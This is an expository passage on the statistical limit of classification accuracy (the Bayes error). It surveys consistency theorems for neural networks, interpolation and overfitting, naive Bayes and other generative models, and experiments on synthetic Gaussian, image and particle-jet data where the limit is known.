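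However, the theorem assumes a very large network when nothing is known in advance about a good stopping point. It uses n^(40(1−ξ)/3) hidden units and n^(1−ξ)/8 steps, where ξ is any number between 0 and 1. With 1,000 training cases and ξ = ½, that means 10²⁰ hidden units and about four steps. Much smaller networks are enough when the classes hardly overlap. In all cases, the weights stay close to their random starting values, so the theorem does not cover networks that learn useful features in their hidden layers.

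Drews and Kohler (2022), in *On the universal consistency of an over-parametrized deep neural network estimate*, prove a similar result for many small deep networks that run in parallel and whose outputs are combined in a weighted sum. Their result is for regression, which means predicting a number, but it carries over to classification. If the labels are 0 and 1, regression estimates η, and the bound 2E|f − η| ensures that the error converges to R*. The number of parallel networks must grow faster than n^(2d), where d is the number of features. For two features and 1,000 cases, this is more than a trillion. The weights inside the small networks barely change, and training mostly adjusts how their outputs are combined. Drews and Kohler call this "representation guessing", as opposed to representation learning.

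*Wide and Deep Neural Networks Achieve Optimality for Classification* (Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler, 2022) analyzes networks whose width and depth both go to infinity. Gradient descent on an infinitely wide network is equivalent to a kernel method, which classifies a new case by combining the training labels according to each training case's similarity to the new one. As the depth also grows, the network becomes one of three simple classifiers, depending on the function φ that its hidden units apply. Let z be a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

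| Averages over z | Classifier in the limit |
|---|---|
| φ(z) averages 0, its slope does not | Weighted vote, with weights of roughly 1/distance^a |
| φ(z) and its slope both average 0 | Class of the nearest training case |
| φ(z) does not average 0 (usual result) | Most common class in the training sample |

Only the weighted vote can reach the Bayes error, which it does when a equals d, the number of features. This requires −ln(A²)/ln(B) = d/2, where A is the average slope of φ(z) and B is the average squared slope. For two features, the function (x³ + (√6 − 3)x)/√12 meets the condition. ReLU networks are in the last row. On the table of 1,000 cases, such a classifier would always answer class A and be right 55% of the time.

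This result shows that gradient descent can lead to an optimal classifier, but the network is infinite and its hidden units must apply a function chosen for the number of features. Ordinary ReLU networks have a limited depth, so the poor result for ReLU does not mean that they ignore their inputs. None of these theorems covers a deep network of practical size whose hidden layers change substantially during training. For such networks, the derivation of the posteriors explains why training should move them towards the limit, but how close they get has to be measured by experiment.

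### Networks that fit noisy labels perfectly

Large networks can often fit every training label exactly, including the wrong ones. This is called interpolation, and when classes overlap it means memorising noise. Whether the noise keeps a network from reaching the Bayes error depends on how many new cases it affects.

Mücke and Steinwart show how extreme the difference can be. They divide the space of measurements into small cubes and predict the majority label in each, a method known to be consistent if the cubes shrink slowly enough. They then change the prediction in a tiny neighbourhood of each training case to match its label. The resulting classifier makes no training errors, but almost no new case falls in these neighbourhoods, so it still converges to the Bayes classifier. If they instead start by predicting the minority label in each cube, the same changes remove all training errors,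 but the classifier converges to the opposite of the Bayes classifier. ReLU networks with two hidden layers can represent both classifiers. The construction requires that no single point has positive probability.

*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) follows a 2022 paper by Mallinar and colleagues in calling overfitting benign, tempered or catastrophic. Overfitting is benign if the excess error goes to zero, and tempered if the excess error settles at a constant because some of the memorised noise affects new predictions. It is catastrophic if even the classifier's average prediction, over many training samples, is wrong for a share of cases that does not vanish. The classifier memorises the same amount of noise in all three situations.

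With one feature, overfitting is rarely benign. Ji and colleagues consider any rule that matches all training labels and, between two neighbouring training cases with the same label, predicts that label. Suppose that η is 0.7 throughout some region. Both neighbours then belong to the less likely class in 9% of the gaps between training cases. The rule predicts that class throughout these gaps, so its error rate there is 70% instead of 30%. Its error rate across the region is therefore at least 30% + 0.09 × 40%, or 33.6%. More data make the gaps narrower but do not change the 9% share. Predicting the class of the nearest training case is one such rule, and its error rate in the region is 42%.

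*Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) studies the weighted vote with weights of 1/distance^a for any number of features d. This classifier matches every training label because each training case has infinite weight at its own position. Overfitting is benign only when a equals d. If a is larger, nearby cases dominate the vote, and each wrong label causes errors in a region around it. If a is smaller, distant cases have too much influence and the overfitting is catastrophic. The optimal infinite networks of Radhakrishnan and colleagues correspond to a = d.

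Interpolation is easier to make harmless when there are more features than training cases. A classifier can then fit a mislabeled case by using a direction in which that case differs from nearly all others, which hardly affects predictions for new cases. *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (2025) gives conditions under which a linear classifier's test error approaches the rate of wrong labels, which is the lowest possible error when the classes are otherwise separable. Most earlier results of this kind concerned rather special distributions. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that nearly all the results for neural networks require many more features than training cases. Those results therefore give little information about a classifier trained on ten blood measurements from each of thousands of patients.

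Stopping before the network fits every label is often safer. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) compares early stopping with fitting every label for a single logistic unit that has more weights than training cases, when the true log-odds are linear. With early stopping, the probabilities converge to the true posteriors, and the number of cases needed to reach a small excess error grows only polynomially as that error shrinks. Interpolating methods, which fit every training label, can need exponentially many cases, and gradient descent that runs forever does not give correct probabilities. For regression, Kohler and Krzyżak (2019) prove in *Over-parametrized deep neural networks do not generalize well* that certain large networks trained to the lowest possible training loss do not achieve the best possible rate of convergence.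 Drews and Kohler cite a later proof that no interpolating regression method converges for every distribution of the features.

A network with 100% training accuracy can therefore have an error rate at the Bayes error or far above it. Mücke and Steinwart conclude that there is no statistically sound way to tell good interpolating networks from bad ones using the training set alone, so an engineer has to compare them on cases not used for training.

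## When does a Bayesian model approach the limit?

A Bayesian model estimates each class's prior probability and the density of the features within each class, then applies Bayes' formula. Its accuracy approaches the limit if these estimates approach the true values. If the model cannot represent the true densities, its accuracy may level off far below the limit, even with more data. But some models with wrong densities still reach the limit, because accuracy depends only on which class the model ranks as most probable.

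### Three uses of the name "Bayes"

The Bayes classifier needs no training because it uses the true distributions, but a Bayesian model has to estimate them. Researchers also call a Bayesian model a generative classifier, because its densities could generate artificial cases. A discriminative classifier, such as a perceptron, learns the posteriors or the boundary directly.

Bayesian inference can estimate the unknown parameters of any model. It starts with a prior distribution over the possible parameter values, multiplies each value's prior probability by the probability of the data under that value, and rescales the products to sum to 1. It then averages predictions over the resulting posterior distribution. This prior and posterior describe uncertainty about the parameters, whereas the class priors and posteriors describe the cases.

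For example, suppose a training sample from the table of 1,000 cases includes ten members of class B, none with a low reading. Counting estimates the share of B with a low reading as 0. Bayesian inference that starts with all combinations of the three shares equally likely estimates it as (0 + 1)/(10 + 3), or 7.7%. Both estimates approach the true share, 11.1%, as the sample grows, and a Bayesian model can use either. Bayesian inference can also train a neural network that has no class densities.

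### From training cases to a decision

Metzner and colleagues used two Bayesian models. The first fits a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix to each class:

1. Sort the training cases by class.
2. Calculate the mean μ_i and the covariance matrix Σ_i of each class i.
3. For a new case x, calculate a score for each class: ln π_i − ½ ln|Σ_i| − ½(x − μ_i)ᵀ Σ_i⁻¹ (x − μ_i).
4. Choose the class with the highest score.

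The score is the logarithm of the class's scaled density, minus a constant shared by all classes. The determinant |Σ_i| is larger for a class that is more spread out. With D features, each class has D means and D(D + 1)/2 variances and covariances to estimate, which is 65 numbers for 10 features and about 308,000 for a 784-pixel image.

The second model is naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each class. It multiplies one density per feature:

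p(x|i) = p_1(x_1|i) × p_2(x_2|i) × … × p_D(x_D|i)

Metzner and colleagues estimated each of these densities with a kernel density estimate, which puts a narrow Gaussian bump on every training value and averages the bumps. The estimate can have any shape, including one with several peaks. They set the width of the bumps by Scott's rule, which multiplies the standard deviation of the n training values by n^(−1/5). With 4,000 training cases per class, the width is about 0.19 standard deviations. As n grows, the bumps narrow slowly enough that more of them overlap at each point, so the estimate approaches practically any true density.

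### Why correct densities lead to the limit

Suppose that a model picks class j at some x where class k is the best choice. The estimated scaled density of j must then be at least as high as that of k, although the true one is lower. The true gap between the two curves is therefore no larger than the sum of the errors in the two estimates. Integrating over x gives a bound on the excess error, with hats marking the estimates:

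R(h) − R* ≤ Σ_i ∫ |π̂_i p̂(x|i) − π_i p(x|i)| dx

This bound is the counterpart, for density estimates, of the bound 2E|f − η| for perceptrons. Its right-hand side goes to zero if the estimates converge to the true curves. The full-covariance model therefore reaches the limit when every class is Gaussian, and naive Bayes with kernel densities reaches it when the features are independent within each class, whatever the shape of their densities.

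To approach the limit, a model also needs the right class priors. Both models of Metzner and colleagues assume that all classes are equally common. In the earlier example of two Gaussians with priors of 0.7 and 0.3, this assumption lowers the accuracy by 2 percentage points, however large the training sample. Using the class shares in the training sample as priors solves the problem if the sample has the same mix of classes as the population.

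### Two classes that differ only in correlation

Suppose that two equally common Gaussian classes have two features, each with mean 0 and variance 1 in both classes. The correlation between the features is +0.8 in class 1 and −0.8 in class 2. In the logarithm of the ratio of the densities, the squared terms cancel and leave

ln[p(x|1) / p(x|2)] = 4.44 x_1 x_2

The Bayes classifier therefore picks class 1 when the features have the same sign and class 2 when they have opposite signs. To find its accuracy, write x_2 for class 1 as 0.8x_1 + 0.6z, where z is a standard Gaussian variable independent of x_1. The point (x_1, z) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. Both features are positive within a wedge of angle π/2 + arcsin(0.8), and both are negative in the opposite wedge. Dividing the two angles by the full circle gives

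accuracy limit = ½ + arcsin(0.8)/π = 0.795

Class 2 has the same accuracy by symmetry.

| Classifier, with unlimited training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 50% |
| Single logistic unit | 50% |
| Best single straight cut | 62.1% |
| Best pair of cuts on x_1 + x_2 | 74.2% |
| Gaussian model with full covariance | 79.5% |

Naive Bayes can do no better than guessing, because each feature on its own has the same distribution in both classes. The logistic unit outputs ½ for every case, as it does for two classes with equal means and different spreads. The best straight cut is on the sum of the features, whose variance is 3.6 in class 1 and 0.4 in class 2. Assigning cases with a sum above 0.99 to class 1 correctly classifies 30.0% of class 1 and 94.2% of class 2.

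Metzner and colleagues describe a repair for naive Bayes called random dimensionality expansion. It multiplies the list of features by a random matrix with many more rows than columns, producing many new features that are random weighted sums of the old ones. Even if no original feature differs between the classes, some of the sums usually do.

In this example, naive Bayes needs only the sum x_1 + x_2 and the difference x_1 − x_2 to reach 79.5%, because they are independent within each class and their variances differ between the classes. Many random sums also work, because their contributions to the log-odds average out to a positive multiple of x_1x_2, which has the correct sign. But the sums repeat the same information and naive Bayes counts it each time, so with 100 random sums the estimated log-odds are typically about 19 times too large. The repair is not guaranteed to work in general,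 since in other problems counting dependent features as independent can favour the wrong class.

### When wrong probabilities still give the right class

Domingos and Pazzani (1997), in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*, explain why naive Bayes often works even when its assumption that features are independent within each class is false. It can get the probabilities wrong and still pick the more probable class.

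They illustrate this with three features, A, B and C, where B is an exact copy of A, and A and C are independent. The two classes are equally common. Let p be the probability of class 1 given A alone, and q the probability given C alone. The best rule ignores B and picks class 1 when q > 1 − p. Naive Bayes counts A twice and picks class 1 when

q > (1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

If p is 0.6, the best rule requires q above 0.40 and naive Bayes requires q above 0.31, so they disagree only when q is between 0.31 and 0.40. If all combinations of p and q were equally common, the two rules would disagree in 9.7% of cases, even though the independence assumption is completely wrong for A and B.

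Domingos and Pazzani also prove that naive Bayes makes the best decision in half the volume of the space of possible true and estimated probabilities. This is weak support for naive Bayes, because the calculation lets the true probability vary independently of the estimates, and any rule would then be right half the time. Their results for particular problems are more informative. Suppose a case belongs to class 1 if all of several yes-or-no features are "yes" and to class 2 otherwise, and all combinations of features are equally common. Naive Bayes then classifies every case correctly, even though the features are dependent within class 2. With two features, it gives a case with two "yes" answers a 75% probability of class 1 instead of 100%, but it still chooses the right class.

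Naive Bayes fails on some similar problems. If class 1 requires at least 8 "yes" answers out of 25, naive Bayes also assigns cases with 6 or 7 to class 1. These cases make up 2.0% of all combinations, so its error rate is 2.0% although the Bayes error is zero. In preliminary tests, Domingos and Pazzani corrected this kind of error by adding a suitable constant to one class's score.

In their experiments on 28 datasets, naive Bayes averaged 79.1% accuracy, compared with 77.2% for C4.5, a program that learns decision trees. The amount of dependence between pairs of features explained only 4% of the variation in the difference in accuracy between the two methods. So dependence between features is not enough reason to reject naive Bayes, although the correlation example shows that it can make the method useless.

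### Bayesian inference with a wrong model

Grünwald and Langford (2007) prove in *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* that when the probability model is wrong, Bayesian inference can fail to find the best classifier in a given set, no matter how much data it has.

The construction uses an infinite list of classifiers, c_0, c_1, c_2, ..., each of which returns the value of its own yes-or-no feature as the class. Bayesian inference needs probabilities, so the construction also makes the common assumption that a classifier is wrong with the same probability θ on every case. The prior covers both the choice of classifier and θ. The prior probability of the kth classifier falls only slightly faster than 1/k.

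In one version of their construction, 40% of cases are hard and 60% are easy. On hard cases, every feature is an independent coin toss. On easy cases, c_0 is always right, while the other classifiers all agree with each other, and we can take their shared answer to be wrong one time in 12. The error rate is then 20% for c_0 and 25% for every other classifier. The features don't help with the hard cases, so c_0 is also the Bayes classifier. The model is wrong only because it assumes a constant error rate, whereas c_0 is wrong on half of the hard cases and none of the easy ones.

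A sample of m cases contains about 0.4m hard ones. A given bad classifier gets all of them right by luck with probability 2^(−0.4m), but among roughly the first 2^(0.4m) bad classifiers, one probably does. This lucky classifier has a training error of only 5%. Its posterior probability depends on its prior and on how well it fits the labels. Both can be measured in bits, which are minus the base-2 logarithm of a probability, so fewer bits mean a higher posterior. For large m, the main terms are:

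| | Prior | Fit to the labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| c_0 | 0 | 0.722m | 0.722m |
| Lucky classifier | 0.400m | 0.286m | 0.686m |

The lucky classifier gets the higher posterior probability, by a factor that grows exponentially with m. A larger sample reveals its errors, but by then another classifier further down the list has been just as lucky. Averaging over the posterior doesn't help, because almost all the weight is on bad classifiers and they make the same mistakes on easy cases. The error rate therefore stays at 25% or more. With other settings, the proof allows an error of up to about 25.9% when the best classifier has 20%. Using only the most probable classifier can give an error of up to about 36%.

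Grünwald and Langford show that another method does converge to the lowest error rate in the set, for every distribution. It uses the same prior P(c) but chooses the classifier c with the smallest value of

training error + √((ln(1/P(c)) + ln m) / 2m)

For large m this is about 0.20 for c_0 and 0.42 for the lucky classifier.

Grünwald and Langford also respond to the objection that their example is unnatural. They agree that it is unlikely to occur in practice, but argue that related failures might. Another objection is that Bayesian inference was never meant for wrong models. They reply that wrong models are very hard to avoid in classification. To check that their way of turning classifiers into probabilities was reasonable, they asked three Bayesians how they would do it, and all three chose the same method.

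The failure requires an infinite or very flexible set of classifiers. With a finite number N of classifiers, Bayesian inference eventually recovers, but it can do worse than the alternative method while m is below about log N. Letting the error rate depend on x in every possible way would also remove the problem, but it might require far more data. Mixing the models does not always help. In an example with three classifiers that each have an error rate of one third, the best-fitting mixture is wrong half the time.

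### How quickly each type of classifier levels off

A density model with a wrong assumption levels off above the Bayes error, but it may reach that level with little data. *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) compares naive Bayes with logistic regression, the single logistic unit described earlier. Both have straight boundaries in the versions analysed. With unlimited data, a method that finds the best straight boundary is at least as accurate as naive Bayes. But to get close to its own limit, it needs a number of training cases roughly proportional to the number of features n, whereas naive Bayes may need only about log n.

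Naive Bayes needs fewer cases because it estimates each feature's distribution separately. With n yes-or-no features, it estimates 2n proportions. By a standard probability bound, 200 ln(80n) training cases per class are enough to get all of them within 0.05 of their true values with 95% probability. That is about 1,340 cases per class for 10 features and 2,260 for 1,000. Small errors in many proportions can still add up, so Ng and Jordan also require that few cases have estimated log-odds close to zero relative to the number of features. This is plausible when most features carry some information about the class.

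Their theorem about the plateaus assumes that the discriminative method minimises the number of errors. Ordinary logistic regression minimises the logistic loss instead, which does not always give the best straight boundary. *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2023) extends the analysis to the logistic loss and finds that the number of cases needed is still at least proportional to n.

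In experiments on 15 datasets, Ng and Jordan found that naive Bayes was often better with small samples and logistic regression with larger ones. *Discriminative classification with generative features* (2025) repeats the usual conclusion that naive Bayes should do better only when the sample is small. Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, doubt that this conclusion applies to density models in general. They point out that logistic regression did not overtake naive Bayes on six of the 15 datasets, mainly because the training sets were too small.

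Xue and Titterington also reran the eight datasets with continuous features. The pattern appeared on all eight when the Gaussian model ignored correlations, as Ng and Jordan's did, but on only six when it used a full covariance matrix shared by both classes. The full-covariance model was better than logistic regression with small samples and about as good with large ones. That makes sense, because the higher plateau comes from a wrong assumption about the densities, not from estimating them. If the classes really are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix, both methods approach the Bayes error, and Xue and Titterington cite earlier work showing that the density model uses the data more efficiently. In the correlation example, the full-covariance model's error levels off far lower than that of logistic regression on the original features.

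Researchers have since made similar comparisons with neural networks. *Generative or Discriminative?* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which generative versions of LSTMs, a type of network for sequences such as text, were more accurate than discriminative ones when training data were scarce. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) tested generative classifiers on five datasets. On three, the generative classifiers were significantly more accurate than discriminative ones even on test cases from the same distribution as the training data, which the paper interprets as a sign of less overfitting. These experiments compared classifiers at particular sample sizes, so they don't show which type has the lower plateau.

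### Bayesian neural networks

A Bayesian neural network learns the posteriors directly, like an ordinary perceptron, but uses Bayesian inference for its weights. Training produces a distribution over networks, and the classifier averages their output probabilities.

In *Variational Bayes Neural Network*, Bhattacharya, Liu and Maiti (2020) prove that the error of such a classifier converges to the Bayes error. They consider two classes whose true log-odds are a continuous function of the features. The network has one hidden layer, whose size grows like n^a for some a between 0 and 1, where n is the number of training cases. The prior on each weight is Gaussian, with limits on how fast its mean and variance may grow. The failure that Grünwald and Langford describe does not occur under these conditions, because the growing network can approximate any continuous log-odds and so does not force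 the error rate to be the same for every x.

The exact posterior over the weights is usually too hard to compute. Bhattacharya and colleagues therefore also study a variational approximation, which replaces it with the closest distribution that gives each weight an independent Gaussian. The error of this classifier also converges to the Bayes error, but the guaranteed rate is slower. In one setting their theorem covers, the bound on the excess error shrinks like n^(−1/4) for the exact posterior and n^(−1/6) for the approximation. Halving the bound then takes 16 times as many cases with the exact posterior and 64 times as many with the approximation. These rates also assume that networks with moderate weights approximate the true log-odds quickly enough.

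The theorems that give the best rates for ordinary neural networks usually require the designer to match the network's size to the smoothness of the unknown function. Lee, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Posterior Contraction for Sparse Neural Networks in Besov Spaces with Intrinsic Dimensionality* that a Bayesian neural network with a suitable prior achieves nearly the best possible rate even when the smoothness is unknown. One of their priors sets most weights to exactly zero. The rate is n^(−s/(2s+d*)), where s measures smoothness and d* is the effective number of dimensions, which can be much smaller than the number of features. With s = 2, halving the error takes 128 times as many cases if d* is 10 but only 8 times as many if d* is 2.

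*Sieve-free ReLU Bayesian priors with near-minimax posterior contraction* (2026) proves a similar result for a fractional posterior, which gives the data less weight than ordinary Bayesian inference does. Both results are for squared error in regression. Lee and colleagues also assume Gaussian noise, but the noise in class labels of 0 and 1 is not Gaussian, so their main theorem does not directly give a rate for classification.

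These theorems all describe the exact posterior or the best approximation of a given kind. In practice, the optimiser searching for a variational approximation may stop at a local optimum, where the guarantee of reaching the Bayes error does not apply.

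## Do classifiers reach the limit in experiments where it is known?

Researchers must know the true distributions to measure exactly how far a classifier's error exceeds the Bayes error, so they generate artificial data. On Gaussian classes with a few features, ordinary perceptrons and suitable Bayesian models come about as close to the limit as the tests can measure. On artificial images and particle data, strong neural networks get close on some problems and clearly fall short on others.

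### Two classes with two features

In experiments published in December 2022, Metzner and colleagues compared a perceptron with the two Bayesian models from the previous section, naive Bayes and the Gaussian model with full covariance. The perceptron had one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units and minimised cross-entropy. Each data set had 10,000 cases, divided equally between the classes, with 8,000 for training and 2,000 for testing.

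The first experiment used two Gaussian classes with different correlations between their features. Metzner and colleagues moved the class centres from the same point to a distance of 5 apart. The limit, computed on the grid described earlier, rose from about 62% to nearly 100%. It was above 50% even when the centres coincided because the correlations differed.

The perceptron and the full-covariance model matched the calculated limit at every distance between the centres. Naive Bayes, which ignores correlation, fell below the limit when the centres were close together, but reached it with random dimensionality expansion, the repair described earlier.

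This is good evidence for this problem, because the limit was calculated independently of the classifiers. But each test set had only 2,000 cases, too few to rule out very small shortfalls.

### More features and stronger correlations

Metzner and colleagues then varied the number of features D, a separation setting S and a correlation setting C. Every feature has a variance of 1. Its mean is 0 in one class and a random number between 0 and S in the other. Each correlation within a class is a random number between 0 and C, or between C − 1 and 1 if C is above 1. For each combination of settings, they generated 100 data sets, trained all three classifiers on each and averaged the accuracies.

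| Setting varied | Fixed settings | Perceptron and full-covariance model | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | S = 0.1, C = 1 | Rise from about 50% to a high accuracy | Stays poor |
| D | S = 1, C = 1 | Rise from about 60% to a high accuracy | Rises, but less |
| S | D = 5, C = 0 | Rise from 50% to 100% | The same |
| S | D = 5, C = 1 | Rise from about 80% | Rises from 50% |
| C | D = 5, S = 0.1 | Rise, then level off at about 80% | At most about 55% |
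| C | D = 5, S = 1 | Rise from about 75% | Falls from about 75% |

When C is 0, the features are independent and the limit for each data set is Φ(d/2), where d² is the sum of the squared differences between the means. With S = 1 and five features, this limit averages about 73.5% over the random means, which is close to the reported accuracy of about 75%.

For correlated features, Metzner and colleagues had no exact limit to compare with, because, they write in their preprint, an exact calculation is impossible with five features. They instead take the agreement between classifiers as a sign that all have reached the limit. Agreement alone is weak evidence. In the earlier example of two classes that differ only in correlation, naive Bayes and a logistic unit both reach 50% accuracy, although the limit is 79.5%.

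A better reason to believe the result is that the classes really are Gaussian, so the full-covariance model makes the right assumption, and 4,000 training cases per class are plenty for estimating 20 means, variances and covariances. A perceptron that matches this model is therefore probably close to the limit too. The exact limit could also have been computed with Das and Geisler's method for two Gaussian classes.

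The plateau at 80%, which begins at a C of about 0.7, may be an artefact of how the data were generated. Metzner and colleagues interpret it as the true limit for strongly correlated data, but they draw each correlation independently, and some combinations are impossible. If one feature has a correlation of 0.9 with each of two others, those two must have a correlation of at least 0.62 with each other. With five features and C = 1, at least 59% of the data sets have an impossible set of correlations in one class or both. A program cannot draw Gaussian data with impossible correlations, so it has to change them, and those changes may cause the plateau. Metzner and colleagues consider an artefact unlikely because the average correlation kept rising smoothly with C, but the average could rise smoothly even if the changes caused the plateau.

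### Errors in the published formula

Metzner and colleagues define the limit as the accuracy of a classifier that picks the class with the highest density, p(x|i). This leaves out the priors, so the definition is correct only for equally common classes. For two Gaussian classes with d = 2 and priors of 0.7 and 0.3, it gives 84.1%, but the limit is 86.1%, as calculated earlier. The paper also gives a formula with priors, as an option for Bayesian models, but does not use it to define the limit.

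Another equation weights each class's accuracy by its prior, adds up the results and divides by the number of classes, K. The priors already sum to 1, so this would give a perfect two-class classifier an accuracy of 50%. The division by K is probably a misprint, because a worked example in the same paper leaves it out. Neither mistake affects the experiments above, which used equally common classes.

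The experiments by Metzner and colleagues were new in 2022, but their analytical result on how class overlap limits accuracy was decades old, as the work of Hoel and Peterson and of Chow shows. Metzner and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, they are the first to derive it. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) credits the two-class formula R* = E[min(η(x), 1 − η(x))] to a 1968 paper by Thomas Cover.

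### How the error falls as the sample grows

*Is the performance of my deep network too good to be true?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) tested how much training data a perceptron needs on four problems, each with two Gaussian classes. Two problems had two features and elongated clouds. The other two had 10 and 20 features and round clouds with a standard deviation of 1. In these two, every feature had a mean of 0 in one class and 1 in the other, so the class means are √10 and √20 apart and the Bayes errors are 5.7% and 1.3%.

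The perceptron had two hidden layers of 500 units each. Ishida and colleagues trained it on samples of 2 to about 1,000 cases per class and repeated each test ten times with new data. The test error fell towards the Bayes error as the sample grew, but came close only with the larger samples.

Some of the excess error in small samples is unavoidable. With ten features, a method that correctly assumes the clouds are round and equally wide, and so estimates only their centres, still has an expected error of roughly 8% with 8 training cases per class and 6% with 32. A perceptron also has to learn the shape of the boundary. It did slightly better when Ishida and colleagues trained it with soft labels, here the true posteriors of the training cases, because a posterior of 0.7 contains more information than a single class drawn with that probability.

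They also estimated the Bayes error from the perceptron's own output f(x), by averaging min(f(x), 1 − f(x)) over the cases. This would be correct if f were the true posterior. The estimate was too low in three of the four problems, which they attribute to overconfidence. An overconfident network's outputs are too close to 0 or 1, which makes min(f(x), 1 − f(x)) too small.

The underestimate can be large. For the overconfident network described earlier, which reaches the limit on the table of 1,000 cases, the smaller probabilities average 1%, while the Bayes error is 20%. Someone who trusted those probabilities would think the network could improve by 19 points, when it cannot improve at all. In the experiments, training on soft labels removed the underestimate, but creating those labels required knowing the true posteriors.

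### Images with a known Bayes error

Gaussian clouds are much simpler than photographs. Theisen and colleagues (2021) built more realistic tests with normalizing flows, the invertible neural networks mentioned earlier. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a flow on a collection of real images. It learns a Gaussian distribution for each class, with separate means and a shared covariance matrix, and an invertible map T that turns points from these Gaussians into images.
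2. Generate a labelled image by choosing a class, drawing a point z from its Gaussian and calculating x = T(z).
3. Calculate the Bayes error of the Gaussians by numerical integration. Because an invertible map leaves the Bayes error unchanged, the generated images have the same one.

The result is exact for the generated images, apart from a small numerical error, even if the flow models the real images poorly.

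The method can also make the task easier or harder. Multiplying the covariance matrix by τ² widens every Gaussian by a factor of τ, which Theisen and colleagues call the temperature. With two equally common classes, the separation changes from d to d/τ, so the limit becomes Φ(d/(2τ)). If d is 4, for example, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers the limit from 97.7% to 84.1%. Raising the temperature never lowers the Bayes error, however many classes there are.

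Theisen and colleagues generated artificial versions of MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), each with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, as in the originals. For the digits, they trained a standard convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. For the clothing, they used Wide-ResNet-28-10, a much larger convolutional network whose performance on the real Fashion-MNIST was close to the best available.

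| Artificial data | Close to the Bayes error | Clear gap |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Temperature below 1 | Temperature above 1.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Temperature below 0.5 | Temperature above 1 |

At a temperature of 1, the artificial clothing images had a Bayes error of 3.4%. Theisen and colleagues tested four networks on them: a linear classifier, a perceptron with one hidden layer of 500 units, the 2012 network AlexNet and the Wide-ResNet. The newer networks did better, but even the Wide-ResNet's error was well above 3.4%.

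These results cover only networks from 2021 and one sample size, so they do not show whether more images or a different network would have closed the gap.

### A larger test in 2026

In *Beyond the Loss Curve*, Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a newer type of flow and newer networks. They trained a separate flow for each of three classes of animal faces (cats, dogs and wild animals). Each flow gives the exact density of any image it generates, so Bayes' formula gives the exact posteriors. The Bayes error was 0.23%, which limits accuracy to 99.77%.

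They then trained five networks on 50,000 generated images.

| Network | Accuracy | Excess error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 98.0% | 1.75 |
| ResNet-18 | 97.7% | 2.05 |
| Swin | 97.7% | 2.10 |
| MobileNet | 97.7% | 2.12 |
| ViT-Base | 97.0% | 2.80 |

All five are within 3 percentage points of the limit, but their error rates are about 9 to 13 times the Bayes error. Khorasani and colleagues write that longer training closes the gap. If so, most of the gap comes from optimisation error rather than a shortage of images.

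They also measured how far each network's average cross-entropy was above the lowest possible value, which is 0.012 on these images. For ResNet-18, the excess fell from 0.160 with 100 training images to 0.026 with 40,000. For ViT-Base, a transformer they trained from scratch, it fell only from 0.131 to 0.117. Transformers have fewer built-in assumptions about images than convolutional networks, and usually need more data or earlier training on other images.

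Khorasani and colleagues describe the decline as a power law, with the excess proportional to N^(−α) for N training images. Their estimates of α vary so much that they are hard to use for predictions. For ResNet-50 they report 0.039, which means that halving the excess would take about 50 million times as many images. The figures for the smaller ResNet-18 imply an α of about 0.3, so halving the excess would take only about ten times as many.

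They also argue that when the floor makes up most of the loss, as it can in large samples, a flat loss curve can hide continued learning. The floor did not make up most of ResNet-18's loss here, because its excess with 40,000 images was 0.026, still more than twice the floor.

### Particle jets

Geuskens, Gite and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on jets, the sprays of particles that high-energy collisions produce. In *The Fundamental Limit of Jet Tagging*, they asked how well a classifier can distinguish jets produced by top quarks from ordinary jets. They trained a separate generative transformer on each class of simulated jets. Each transformer generates a jet one particle at a time, as a language model generates words, and gives the exact probability that it would generate any given jet. The ratio of the two models' probabilities therefore gives the best possible classifier for the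 generated jets.

Geuskens and colleagues trained several leading classifiers on 10 million generated jets per class. At a threshold that accepts half of all top jets, the best ones wrongly accepted about 1 in 550 ordinary jets, whereas the optimal classifier accepted 1 in 3,300. Raising the training sample from 1 million to 10 million jets per class helped only a little.

This sixfold gap looks larger than the gaps on images partly because physicists care about very rare false alarms. When the classes are equally common, the gap changes the overall error rate at that threshold by less than 0.1 percentage points.

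In the same study, the classifier no longer reached the limit as the data became more complex. It matched the optimum when given only the first one or two particles of each jet. Beyond five particles it began to fall short, while the optimum kept improving until about 60.

Pang, Faroughy and colleagues (2025), in *SURFing to the Fundamental Limit of Jet Tagging*, reproduced the gap but attributed it to the generator. They built a second, flow-based generator and found that a leading classifier came within a factor of two of the optimum for that generator's jets at the same threshold. To find out which generator gave the misleading result, they trained a transformer on jets from the flow, for which the true optimum is known. The transformer made the two classes look far easier to separate than they were.

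They suspect that the transformer partly memorised its training jets. Memorisation would add fine patterns to each class, which the exact probabilities reflect but a classifier can hardly learn. In line with this, the apparent optimum was much higher when the transformers were trained on fewer jets, while the classifier's performance hardly changed except at the smallest training sizes.

Small errors in a generator matter most when the classes barely overlap. Pang and colleagues illustrate this with the ten-feature Gaussian problem that Ishida and colleagues used. Moving the class means from 0 and 1 to −0.1 and 1.1 is hard to notice in either class, but it cuts the Bayes error from 5.7% to 2.9%. At a threshold that accepts half of one class, the false-alarm rate falls from about 1 in 1,300 to 1 in 13,500.

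Both groups agree that classifiers fall short of the optimum on jets from the transformer, but they disagree about whether the same gap exists for the original simulated jets. The flow is not a perfect model either, since a classifier can partly tell its jets from the originals, and Pang and colleagues do not rule out that some gap remains.

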